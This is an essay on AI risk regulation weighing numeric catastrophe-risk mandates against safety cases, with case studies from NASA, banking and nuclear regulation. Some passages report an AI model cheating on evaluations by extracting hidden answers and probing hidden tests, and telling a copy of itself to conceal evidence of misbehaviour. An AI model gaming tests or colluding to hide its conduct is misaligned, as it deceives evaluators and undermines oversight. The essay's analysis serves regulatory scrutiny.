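They also found a flaw in the template that Barrett and colleagues used. The template gives evidence for the claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but no argument for why that evidence is enough. Feakins and colleagues warn that safety cases without proper risk management behind them can become "paper safety", documents that merely confirm what the developer had already decided.

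Feakins and colleagues think that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, makes a related criticism when he says that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. His criticism resembles the objection to numeric estimates, except that the safety case, rather than the number, takes attention away from the evidence. They reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development.

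The Nimrod Review of 2009 shows how badly a safety case can fail. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently prepared a safety case for the aircraft for the Ministry of Defence. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the review, found that the safety case was full of errors and missed the most important dangers. The people involved had assumed that an aircraft with about 30 years of service was safe anyway, and they treated the work as form-filling. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. QinetiQ, an outside company that was supposed to provide independent advice, failed to do so properly.

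The Nimrod team sorted hazards into categories of likelihood and severity, so a calculated total was not why they missed the danger. Leaving numbers out of a filing therefore doesn't guarantee careful reasoning. Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases" and making them shorter and easier to understand. Feakins and colleagues report that the ministry rejected risk cases. Some AI researchers now want regulators to review a risk case alongside each safety case.

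OpenAI has begun to use safety cases for training as well as release, which partly addresses the criticism about timing. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes requiring developers to write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be harder to make rigorous than those in aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities bring new and complex behavior.

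According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, the guidelines call for secure test environments, live monitoring and records that AI agents can't alter. Developers would also track whether models recognize that they are being tested and set thresholds for blocking models. These measures also use numbers, but the numbers come from measurements, so a developer can use them without estimating the chance of a catastrophe. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they fall short of the lifelong safety case that Feakins and colleagues want.

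According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report by the Chinese news site IT之家, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the training run. Performance reviews for the managers responsible for training would also consider how they handled safety. These are real incentives, but all of the reviewers work for the company that wants to train the model. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said that it had introduced safety cases and that its new requirements were slowing its releases.

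### Numbers inside the argument

A developer can put its estimate inside a safety case, so a numeric mandate doesn't have to replace safety cases. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend this to anyone who wants a well-supported probability of harm. The main claim in the example filing would become "the chance of an incident killing more than 50 people is at most 1 in 1,000 per year". The developer would support it with the calculation, the test results and an argument that the list of hazards is complete.

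Under Assurance 2.0, the possibility of deception would be an unresolved defeater, meaning a doubt that could undermine the safety argument. A claim and any others that depend on it remain unsupported until someone has refuted each defeater or reduced it to a minor doubt. The developer could no longer leave deception unaddressed and submit an estimate of 0.1%. It would have to produce evidence against the danger, change the system or make a weaker claim.

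George Apostolakis, a nuclear engineer, similarly argued in "How Useful Is Quantitative Risk Assessment?" (2004) that the results of such assessments should inform decisions alongside other safety analysis and never be the only basis for them. He also listed things that the assessments handled poorly, including software failures, human error during accidents and an organisation's safety culture. All of these matter for AI, so his argument supports using a developer's estimate as advice and counts against using it as a trigger.

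Calculations can also draw attention to hazards that experts have neglected. Jackson and colleagues trace the first large-scale use of the techniques behind probabilistic risk assessment to the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975. Until then, American regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, but the study suggested that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk. In 1979 a stuck valve and operators' mistakes led to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. However, reviewers found that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its overall figures.

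The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission later expanded its use of probabilistic methods, but its 1995 policy said they should complement its existing engineering rules and the principle of several independent layers of protection. Carpenter and colleagues propose a similar separation for AI, in which scenario writers would work independently of underwriters. This could also keep numbers from displacing reasoned arguments, since the writers would have less reason to skip a scenario because it was hard to price.

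None of this shows how often displacement happens. Tribe offered no measurements, and neither Barrett and colleagues nor Feakins and colleagues compared developers that had to produce a number with developers that didn't. Nuclear regulation might provide a better test, because researchers could compare safety submissions from before and after the 1995 policy to see whether plant operators wrote less afterward about hazards they couldn't quantify.

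The demand on analysts' time is easier to predict. Even the small argument about taking a model offline needed seven probabilities, and a full filing would need many more. A large AI company can pay for extra analysts, but people who understand both AI and risk assessment may be hard to find. If the same few people have to produce the estimate and investigate deception, a legal deadline for the estimate will probably delay the investigation.

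## How developers could produce favourable numbers

A developer that wants to release a system benefits from a low risk estimate, and if numeric estimates were required, it would produce the estimate itself. Koessler and colleagues count this conflict of interest among the main arguments against risk thresholds. If a regulator compares the estimate with a fixed limit, everyone working on it knows that a high figure would hurt the company. Estimating the risk also takes so much judgment that a company can steer toward the result it wants, with what Koessler and colleagues call "an added veneer of plausibility".

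Without a risk limit set in advance, a company can argue that whatever risk it has found is acceptable. Setting the limit in advance prevents this, but it also gives the company more reason to lower its estimate, because it can't raise the limit.

Honest analysts' estimates already differ by factors of ten or more, so a developer could, without lying, try several defensible methods and file the lowest result.

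### Choices that lower an estimate

The period an estimate covers is the easiest thing for a developer to change. A yearly risk looks about four times smaller when stated per quarter, although a regulator can reverse this with arithmetic. A short period can also leave out some harms altogether. Koessler and colleagues think 12 months might suit AI companies' business cycle, but they note that developing a biological weapon may take several years.

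Developers could also produce favourable numbers by dividing harm into more categories, if the law limits each category separately. Suppose an AI law allowed a risk of 1 in 10,000 per year for each type of harm, and a developer filed five types at 1 in 12,000 each. All five would pass, although they add up to 1 in 2,400. American rules for rocket launches used to set separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic gas and blast, but now set one limit of 1 in 10,000 for the total risk from all three.

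A developer that reports marginal risk also has to choose a baseline, and Koessler and colleagues say it is unclear whether the baseline should include the developer's own existing models. If it does, a developer could release five models in a row that each add 0.2 percentage points to the yearly risk, and report an increase of 0.2 points each time even though the total increase was 1 point.

A developer could also get a lower estimate by choosing which experts to ask and how to average their answers. Suppose three experts put the yearly risk at 2.7%, 0.25% and 0.05%. The ordinary average is 1%, but the geometric mean is 0.32%. If the developer drops the first expert as an outlier, the ordinary average falls to 0.15%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, the forecasters' median estimate of extinction risk was about an eighth of the AI experts', so asking forecasters instead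 of AI experts could also produce a lower figure.

Finally, the developer decides how much to lower its risk estimate because of its safeguards. A claim that they stop 90% of misuse attempts might come from a test in which a few contractors spent a week trying to get past them, whereas real attackers could spend months.

### From 1 in 100 to 1 in 60,000

These choices multiply. Suppose a developer's best estimate, before counting a new safeguard, is a 1% chance per year of an incident that kills more than 50 people. It then makes four changes:

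| Choice | Divides the figure by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate, per year | – | 1 in 100 |
| Report the risk per quarter | 4 | 1 in 400 |
| Report only the marginal risk | 5 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Use the geometric mean of the experts' answers | 3 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Credit the safeguard with stopping 90% of incidents | 10 | 1 in 60,000 |

The first division is plain arithmetic, but the other three factors are illustrative and could be larger or smaller in a real filing. Dividing by five assumes that four-fifths of the risk would exist without the system, dividing by three roughly matches the three experts above, and dividing by ten accepts the developer's claim about the safeguard.

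The developer could disclose and defend all four choices in an appendix. Only the safeguard makes anyone safer, and if it works as claimed, the total annual risk falls to 1 in 1,000, the figure in the example filing. The remaining factor of 60 comes from how the developer reports the risk.

Suppose a developer reports a marginal risk of 1 in 60,000 per quarter to a regulator whose limit is 1 in 10,000 per year. The regulator would probably notice the quarterly period and convert the figure to 1 in 15,000 per year, which is still within the limit. If it also required total risk instead of marginal risk, the figure would be 1 in 3,000 per year and the system would fail.

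### How much one scoring rule can matter

A single decision about method can change a result substantially, even when nobody is trying to bias it. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer, and in others it used its intermediate submissions to get information about hidden tests.

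METR normally counts cheating as failure, and on that basis it estimated the model's time horizon at 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating raised the estimate to 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes raised it to over 270 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks can measure reliably. METR didn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. Using other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, it judged that the model's abilities were not significantly beyond those of other leading models.

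METR published all three results and explained the differences, so this was not gaming. But a time horizon could be used in a risk estimate, and the highest result was at least 24 times the lowest. A developer that wanted its model to look less capable would choose 11.3 hours, but so would a careful analyst following METR's usual method. A regulator that saw only this figure couldn't tell which of them had filed it.

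A developer could also get a lower estimate by searching less thoroughly for problems. METR was reassured that OpenAI had monitored its internal use of the model extensively and shared the incidents it found. In some of them, the model told another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehavior. If reports like these raised the filed estimate, and a higher estimate could block a release, a company would have a reason to monitor less.

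### Managers and engineers at NASA

Working engineers put the chance of losing a space shuttle and its crew on a flight at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. The physicist Richard Feynman reported these estimates in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the 1986 Challenger accident. At the managers' rate, he noted, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. By the end of the program in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

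Estimates for the shuttle's main engines varied in the same way. NASA's managers put the chance of failure at 1 in 100,000, and engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, put it at 1 in 10,000. NASA's engineers at the Marshall center said 1 in 300, and an independent engineer who advised the agency said 1 or 2 in 100.

Feynman also described a change in the definition of failure. Cracks kept appearing in the engines' turbine blades. America's aviation regulator counted a crack as a failure, but under a looser rule only a completely fractured blade would count. "With this definition no engine has yet failed," Feynman wrote. He accepted that cracks might grow slowly enough for inspectors to find them in time, but doubted that anyone was certain enough of this to rely on it.

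Feynman thought the managers might have wanted to reassure the government so that it kept funding NASA, or might have sincerely believed their figure because they communicated so badly with their engineers. The case shows that people with an interest in a program can estimate a risk to be a thousand times lower than the people who work on the hardware do, but not that anyone chose the number deliberately.

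### Banks that estimated their own risks

Bank regulation is a closer parallel, because the law rewarded low estimates. Banks have to fund part of their lending with capital, which is shareholders' money that can absorb losses. Under the international Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, a bank could use its own models to estimate each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year. A lower estimate reduced the capital the bank needed.

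Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied the 45 German banks that adopted this approach, using loans from 2008 to 2012. Supervisors approved the models for one group of loans at a time, so a bank's estimates could affect its capital for some loans but not yet for others. Because many firms also borrowed from more than one bank, the researchers could compare two banks' estimates for the same firm in the same year, when only one bank stood to gain from a low figure. Estimates that affected capital were 22–29% lower than those that didn't.

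In every year of the study, firms defaulted on the loans under the new system more often than the banks had predicted. If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, or 76% more. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, averaging 8.8% compared with 7.9% on the others, which suggests they knew the loans were risky.

The bias was largest where banks had the most to gain. It was stronger at banks that were short of capital and at banks with a large share of their assets in loans. It was also stronger for the safest borrowers, for whom a small reduction in the estimate saved the most capital. The gap between required capital and actual losses was wider under a version of the rules that let banks estimate more of the inputs.

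Behn and colleagues say their study is not about outright fraud. Banks did not significantly lower their estimates when existing loans moved to the new system. But they underestimated defaults more on loans made in the year after the reform than on loans made in the year before, by about 0.8 percentage points in 2009. The researchers compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. They acknowledge other interpretations are possible, but think the most natural one is that banks used their discretion to reduce the capital they needed.

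A bias of the same size would change the example filing's 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,300 or 1 in 1,400, which is well within the uncertainty of an honest estimate. But an AI developer could understate the risk much further than the banks could before anyone noticed. Some borrowers default every year, and banks had to check their models against the results annually, whereas nobody can check an estimate of a rare catastrophe this way. The German study is therefore better evidence that the incentive biases estimates than of how large the bias would be for AI.

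### Fixed definitions and outside assessors

A regulator can make some of these choices itself. In the worked example, requiring the total risk per year would undo two of the four changes and raise the filed figure from 1 in 60,000 to 1 in 3,000. Also requiring an ordinary average of the experts' answers would raise it to 1 in 1,000. Officials could then concentrate on whether the safeguard stops 90% of incidents. However, a developer could still leave the expert who said 2.7% off the panel.

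Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators deal with such choices by verifying companies' estimates or requiring companies to involve more assessors, including outsiders with different backgrounds. They warn that verification takes a lot of effort and expertise, and that regulators might have to produce their own estimates.

Official approval did not stop German banks from underreporting risk. Supervisors examined each model before a bank could use it to set its capital, and the bank had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years. Behn and colleagues found less underreporting among the few borrowers with a credit rating from an outside agency, perhaps because supervisors could compare that rating with the bank's estimate. This evidence is weak because only 0.1% of the firms had such a rating, but it suggests that a second estimate from someone else could discourage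 underreporting.

The second estimate has to be independent, and current arrangements for testing AI models only partly achieve this. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post. METR understood this review to be a check for confidential information, and says it changed no conclusions as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on private information, so METR told readers not to treat its evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

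Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought that an organisation that sells services to a developer should not later audit it. Jackson and colleagues also list random assignment of evaluators as a subject for research. Random assignment would stop developers from picking the most lenient evaluator, so evaluators couldn't win more work by being lenient. Developers may also need legal protection when they report a danger they haven't yet fixed, since otherwise they have a reason to keep it secret.

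### Separate experts for separate steps

A company could also limit shading by keeping the assessors from seeing how their answers affect the result. Koessler and colleagues suggest that it could ask different people about each stage of a biological attack: forming the idea, acquiring the organism, growing it, preparing it for use and releasing it. Someone who estimates only the chance of successfully growing the organism doesn't know whether the total will be above or below the limit.

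Having a different assessor estimate each factor makes it harder for one person to aim for a particular total, but if the assessors all tend to answer low, their errors can still compound. If all five gave figures 25% too low, roughly the bias Behn and colleagues found, the product would be 0.75⁵, or about 24% of what it should be. An estimate of 1 in 1,000 would become about 1 in 4,200.

The company would still choose the assessors, write the questions and combine the answers. If it left out a route to disaster, none of the assessors could notice. Separating the steps therefore works better if a regulator or outside evaluator runs the process.

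### Letting estimates inform decisions

Koessler and colleagues recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions about AI systems but not determine them, at least until estimates become more reliable. An estimate above the risk threshold might oblige a company to notify its board or the regulator, who could have the power to stop the release. It might also require further tests involving outsiders. The company would weigh the estimate alongside other evidence, particularly whether the model had crossed a capability threshold.

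Koessler and colleagues make this recommendation mainly because the estimates are unreliable, but it would also weaken developers' incentive to understate them. A developer gains less from moving its figure from just above the limit to just below if officials will look at the same test results either way. Some incentive would remain, because a figure above the limit could still lead to extra tests and a warning to the regulator, which can delay a product. When companies use estimates to set capability thresholds, Koessler and colleagues expect the connection between an estimate and its consequences to be less obvious to the people making the estimates, though still noticeable.

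Koessler and colleagues would let a company keep a capability threshold that looks too loose given its own estimate, if it has good reasons to think the estimate is unreliable. A company could use this exception to dismiss high estimates while relying on low ones that are no more reliable. A regulator could guard against this by requiring the company to decide which methods it trusts before it sees the results.

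Replacing a single cutoff between approval and refusal with a more gradual rule would not be enough to stop developers from underreporting risk. The capital that a German bank needed rose smoothly with its estimate of a borrower's risk, and banks still underreported that risk. However, a formula set the capital directly from their estimates, so the German case is not evidence about officials who are free to disregard a number.

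### Shading words

Defenders of a mandate point out that a developer can slant a description at least as easily as a number. The developer could call both a 1 in 100 risk and a 1 in 60,000 risk "remote" without having to justify a baseline or an average.

A NASA document said that crewed spaceflight programs relied on "engineering judgment", while uncrewed ones used numerical probabilities. Before Challenger's last flight, NASA officials knew that hot gas had eroded rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights. The erosion had gone a third of the way to the depth at which a seal had failed in an experiment, so they said there was "a safety factor of three". The phrase sounded reassuring but didn't give any probability that the seals would fail. Feynman objected that the seals weren't supposed to erode at all, and that the erosion was a sign of something wrong with the design.

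This reply works against critics who would replace numbers with general assurances, but less well against those who prefer simple rules that leave companies little discretion. Behn and colleagues think such rules could be more effective for banks. For AI, a rule of this kind might require the same safeguards for every model that passes a certain test of hacking skill, whatever the developer thinks the risk is.

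Simple rules create incentives too. Before Basel II, regulators sorted loans into broad categories and set a fixed capital requirement for each, and banks could earn more by choosing the riskier loans within a category. An AI developer under a simple rule might likewise train a model to score just below the cutoff on the hacking test, or build one that is dangerous in ways the test doesn't measure.

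### How the incentive depends on use

Developers have the strongest incentive to understate their estimates under a trigger, especially if they are close to the limit. If the limit is 1 in 10,000 per year, a developer whose honest estimate is 1 in 9,000 has to lower its figure by only 10%, which is less than the bias among the German banks, whereas a developer whose honest estimate is 1 in 100 would have to lower it a hundredfold. A regulator could look for gaming by checking whether many filings fall just below the limit.

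Jackson and colleagues suggest that using a risk model to enforce a limit may require cautious assumptions and an estimate of how high the risk could be. A developer might then have to report the top of its range, which it could lower by gathering better evidence or by overstating its confidence. A developer with a central estimate of 1 in 1,000 would have to report 1 in 100 if it admitted that it could be wrong by a factor of ten, but only about 1 in 330 if it claimed to be accurate within a factor of three.

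When estimates are used for disclosure, a developer no longer needs a low number to get permission, but a low number may still attract customers and investors. A developer that honestly published 1 in 200 could look worse than a competitor that had used every choice in the worked example to reach 1 in 60,000. Common definitions matter most for this use, because most readers won't convert the figures themselves. Publishing every detail of the calculation could help people plan an attack, so workshop participants favored releasing the general findings widely and giving the sensitive details only to trusted technical bodies.

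Advisory use gives officials the most freedom to ask how different choices by the developer would have changed the result. A mandate could require developers to include the answer in their filings, much as METR reported three results instead of one. A developer would report both total and marginal risk, both the ordinary average and the geometric mean, and figures with and without credit for safeguards. In the worked example, the regulator would see yearly figures ranging from 1 in 100 to 1 in 15,000. The filing would still omit the views of experts the developer chose not to ask.

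## Whether a decision to deploy already implies a number

Advocates of a numeric mandate reply to these objections that the law wouldn't create a risk estimate, because developers already rely on one when they decide to deploy. They argue that a developer that releases a system has compared what it hopes to gain with what could go wrong, and has judged a catastrophe unlikely enough to go ahead. In their view, this is true even of a developer that says nobody can estimate the risk, and a mandate would only make it write the number down.

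Suppose a developer expects a system to bring benefits of $10 billion, and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. If the developer weighs expected costs against expected benefits, it will go ahead only if the probability of a catastrophe (*p*) times the loss is less than the benefit:

*p* × $10 trillion < $10 billion, so *p* < 1/1,000

Releasing the system implies a judgment about the probability of catastrophe, even if the developer declines to name one. If the risk were 1 in 100, the expected loss would be $100 billion, ten times the benefit, and releasing the system would make no sense by the developer's own standards. Holding the system back also implies a judgment, since that would be the better choice only if the probability were above 1 in 1,000.

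### What a release reveals

The figure of 1 in 1,000 depends on valuing the loss at $10 trillion. If the developer values it at $1 trillion, the same decision implies only that it thinks the probability is below 1%. A developer that counts only its own losses of $100 billion could go ahead with a risk of almost 10%. An outsider can infer from the release that the probability times the loss is below $10 billion, but can't tell a developer that thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely from one that cares little about the victims.

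Watching more decisions would narrow the range. Suppose the developer is willing to pay $100 million for a safeguard that halves the risk, but not $2 billion. Halving the risk is worth half the expected loss, so the developer must put the expected loss between $200 million and $4 billion. If it thinks a catastrophe would be a $10 trillion loss, the implied probability is between 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 2,500. If it thinks the loss would be $1 trillion, the range is 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 250. An outsider can use decisions of this kind to estimate the expected loss, but can't work out the probability without also knowing how large a loss the developer has in mind.

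A release is also weak evidence of the developer's estimate of the total risk if the developer thinks a catastrophe could happen without it, because the decision then depends on how much the release changes that risk. A company might believe that the chance of catastrophe is 6% if it leaves the market to a careless rival and 5% if it competes. It would then go ahead despite the 5% risk.

Inferring values from conduct works better where people can measure the risk. Maritime regulators wanted to know how much benefit was enough to outweigh the risk of one death. Koessler and colleagues report that these regulators took the ratio of benefit to risk from aviation, which has good statistics and an excellent safety record, and used companies' revenue to measure the benefits. AI developers have no such accident records, and their revenue would leave out benefits such as scientific advances.

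### Ramsey and Savage

Decision theorists can separate beliefs from values, but their method requires far more choices than a developer makes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* traces it to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who proposed in 1926 to measure how much people value things by offering them gambles. Suppose a developer prefers a full release to a limited release, and a limited release to cancellation. If it is indifferent between a guaranteed limited release and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of full release and a 1/4 chance of cancellation, it values the limited release three-quarters of the way up the scale from cancellation to full release.

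The statistician Leonard Savage showed in 1954 how to infer beliefs as well. Someone who would rather bet on heads than on tails for the same prize presumably thinks heads is more likely, whatever the prize is worth. Savage proved that if a person's preferences satisfy certain axioms, the person chooses as if maximizing expected value, using a scale of values and exactly one set of probabilities. Theorists call such a result a representation theorem.

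In principle, someone could estimate the probability an AI executive assigns to a catastrophe by offering a choice between two bets. One pays $1 million if the system causes an incident killing more than 50 people this year, and the other pays $1 million if a random draw from 1,000 balls picks the one marked ball. Choosing the draw suggests that the executive thinks the incident has a probability below 1 in 1,000. Changing the number of balls until the executive has no preference would give an estimate without anyone having to put a price on the deaths.

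The method assumes that $1 million is worth as much after a catastrophe as before, an axiom called state neutrality. That may be roughly true after an incident that kills 50 people. It is false for human extinction because nobody would be left to spend the prize, so the executive would prefer the draw however likely extinction was.

Savage's theorem also assumes completeness, which means that the person ranks every pair of options. These include options nobody could choose, such as a walk that is miserable and wet whether or not it rains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether anyone should have to rank making two more people literate against letting two more people reach sixty. A developer would have to rank a faster cure for a disease against a slightly smaller chance of a pandemic. If the developer has never settled such comparisons, the theorem doesn't derive a probability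 from its preferences.

Consistency is easier to defend than completeness. A company that would swap A for B and B for C, but would pay to swap C for A, could repeat these trades and lose money each time. This is a reason for a company to make its preferences consistent, but it doesn't show that they already are.

Even consistent preferences don't prove that anyone calculated an expected value. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, a different formula might represent the same preferences and match the person's thinking better, although real beliefs and desires seem to best explain why the expected-value formula fits.

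### Choices that fit no probability

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Daniel Ellsberg (1961) argued that reasonable people sometimes make choices from which nobody can infer probabilities, even roughly. The best-known example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) presents it, is an urn with 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, because they know the odds for red. Many of them would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue", because they know that exactly 60 marbles aren't red.

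No probabilities fit both choices. If *r*, *b* and *y* are the probabilities of the three colors, preferring red to blue means that *r* > *b*. Preferring "not red" to "not blue" means that *b* + *y* > *r* + *y*, so *b* > *r*.

Experiments have found this pattern in many participants, though some recent ones suggest it is rarer than researchers thought. Another explanation, from Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein, is that people suspect whoever offers the bet of having rigged it. Ordinary probabilities can account for the choices once that suspicion is included.

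Ellsberg thought people in these situations act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates. Suppose a cautious developer doubles its best estimate of the risk before deciding. If it refuses to release the system with the $10 billion benefit and $10 trillion loss, an outsider would infer that it puts the risk above 1 in 1,000, but its best estimate could be as low as 1 in 2,000.

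### Ranges instead of numbers

The philosophers Isaac Levi and James Joyce and the statistician Peter Walley have argued that a rational person's belief can be a range of probabilities, a theory called imprecise probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such a belief to a committee whose members each have a precise probability. In its example of drawing a blue marble, the members' probabilities run from 0 to 2/3. Joyce would likewise distinguish a coin known to be fair, with a probability of 0.5 for heads, from an untested coin, for which the range is 0 to 1. Giving 0.5 for both would hide the difference in evidence.

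Suppose the developer's range for the probability of a catastrophe is 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100. If the loss would be $10 trillion, the expected loss is between $100 million and $100 billion, and the $10 billion benefit falls inside that range. Some members of the imaginary committee therefore favor a release and others oppose it. Going ahead doesn't show that the developer thinks the probability is below 1 in 1,000, because a bold developer would release if only part of its range was below that limit, while a cautious one would wait until all of it was.

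Defenders of precise probabilities can answer that the developer had to choose something, and that its choice revealed a preference. But a developer can choose without having a preference, and this differs from being indifferent. If it were indifferent between releasing the system and holding it back, an extra $1 million in benefits from release would make it prefer release. If it couldn't compare the two options, the extra money would make no difference, and it might release the system only because a deadline had arrived.

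Another answer is to keep the single number and add how easily new evidence would change it. A developer could put the risk at 1 in 1,000 and say that one bad test result would raise its estimate to 1 in 50. This shows how thin the evidence is, but it doesn't explain why people would rather bet on red than on blue.

A further problem is that the people who make a company's decisions can disagree. Suppose one director puts the risk of catastrophe at 1 in 100 and the loss at $500 billion, while another puts the risk at 1 in 10,000 and the loss at $50 trillion. Each calculates an expected loss of $5 billion, so both vote to release a system worth $10 billion. If the company averaged their probabilities and their valuations, it would get a risk of about 0.5% and a loss of about $25 trillion, for an expected loss of about $128 billion. It would then reject a release that both directors want. The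 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a proof that when members differ in both beliefs and values, no single compromise can always respect their unanimous preferences. We therefore can't infer the company's own probability from the vote.

Advocates of a mandate can accept most of this, since a developer whose estimate is a range could report the range. Imprecise probability is an objection to the claim that every decision to deploy implies a single probability, and to a law that requires developers to report one.

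### Rules that ignore probability

Expected-value reasoning assumes that any outcome, however bad, is worth risking for a modest gain if its probability is low enough. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern made this an axiom, called continuity, in their 1944 theory of choice, and Savage's theory has a similar one. Many people say that no odds would persuade them to risk their lives for $10. A reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, despite the tiny chance of being killed.

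This is a good reply to anyone who refuses to accept any risk of a terrible outcome. It is weaker against a rule that forbids a particular act, such as a red line. For example, a company that refuses to help customers make nerve gas doesn't reveal how likely it thinks those customers are to use it.

Some rules also permit an activity regardless of how likely it is to cause harm. Koessler and colleagues mention industries that accept a risk if the operator uses the best available technology, or if the people in danger have consented. A developer following the first rule would release a system once it had installed the best available safeguards, whatever risk remained. Its decision could be consistent and carefully reasoned without relying on a numeric estimate.

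### Implicit judgments at AI companies

Koessler and colleagues make a more modest claim that survives these objections. They say companies necessarily accept some risk when they deploy a system, such as a 0.01% increase in the chance that someone acquires a biological weapon. They add that companies already decide implicitly how to value lives and how cautious to be under uncertainty. But a system can add 0.01% to a risk without anyone at the company ever having thought about the probability, so a release that exposes people to a risk doesn't show that anyone estimated it.

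Capability thresholds also presuppose some view of risk. A company that requires extra safeguards once a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, but not while it can only summarize textbooks, has judged the first ability too dangerous without those safeguards. That judgment may be crude. In 2024 Koessler and colleagues found that companies seemed to focus on whether an ability could cause large-scale harm much more than on how likely it was to do so.

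Thresholds that ignore likelihood can permit very different levels of risk. Suppose a company's thresholds and safeguards leave a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 from biological weapons and 1 in 100 from loss of control. Halving the first would remove 0.005 percentage points of risk, and halving the second would remove 0.5 points, a hundred times as much. If each improvement cost $50 million, a company that had never compared the risks might pay for the one that removes less risk.

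A developer that calls a catastrophe "very unlikely" in a safety case needs a limit on its probability, or nobody can say whether the evidence is strong enough. A 2025 post on high-assurance safety cases, which are meant to show that the risk is very low, suggests keeping the total chance of existential catastrophe below 0.25% over a company's lifetime. An existential catastrophe would kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's future. Spread evenly over ten years, 0.25% is about 1 in 4,000 per year. Ideally, according to the post, the limit would apply to the whole industry, which would leave each of five equal companies with about 1 in 20,000 per year.

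The author chose 0.25% by weighing considerations such as deaths from old age, early deaths and human control of the future, but was also sympathetic to 1%. The limit is therefore a moral judgment. An optimist and a pessimist about AI could both accept it and still disagree about whether a system meets it.

The post also predicts that AI companies probably wouldn't pause even if they thought they were imposing a 5% risk of existential catastrophe every year. One reason is that a company that considers itself more responsible than its rivals may expect that pausing would leave AI development to them. If that is right, advocates can't infer from a company's continued model releases that it believes the risk is low.

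### Inconsistent valuations

People who don't state their valuations may also contradict themselves without noticing. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) collected American estimates of the cost per year of life saved for 587 measures. Some saved more money than they cost, and others cost over $10 billion per year of life saved. The median was $19,000 for medical care, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances. At those prices, the money that saves one year of life by controlling toxic substances would save about 147 years through medical care.

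A society with one implicit value for a year of life would pay for every measure that costs less than that per year of life saved, and for none that costs more. In a follow-up study, Tammy Tengs and John Graham estimated that the United States could save 60,200 more lives a year by moving money to cheaper measures, or save as many lives as it already did for $31.1 billion less.

The legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling found a serious problem with using these studies as evidence of what people do. Many of the measures were never carried out, as she explains in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* (2002), and a government isn't being inconsistent when it turns down such measures. Nine of the ten most expensive in the first study were toxin controls that regulators had never put into effect. The most expensive, at $99 billion for each year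 of life saved, would have controlled chloroform from paper mills, and no agency had even proposed it.

The follow-up study included 90 environmental measures, of which the Environmental Protection Agency had implemented only 11. Tengs said that the study assumed no implementation for just 20 of its 185 measures, so it must have counted at least 59 of the 79 measures the agency had not implemented as at least partly implemented. She explained that companies might have adopted some controls voluntarily. Heinzerling thought this implausible for such expensive measures. *A Response to Lisa Heinzerling's Article* (Tengs, 2002) addressed the criticisms and restated the conclusion that shifting money could save more lives.

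Heinzerling also objected that the studies left out every benefit except the lives that analysts had counted. A pollution rule might also prevent illness or protect wildlife, so its cost doesn't show how much the government values a year of life. An outsider would have the same difficulty inferring a developer's risk estimate from an AI release, because the developer's conduct reflects several values and beliefs at once. The studies make it plausible that unstated valuations are inconsistent, but the degree of inconsistency is uncertain.

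Stated limits do not always agree either. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Some of that 100,000-fold difference may reflect different benefits, but a developer's written limit could still differ from everyone else's.

### From an implicit number to a legal duty

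Even if a developer has a probability in mind, it still needs a reason to disclose that number, a regulator needs a reason to receive it, and a legislature needs a reason to require the disclosure.

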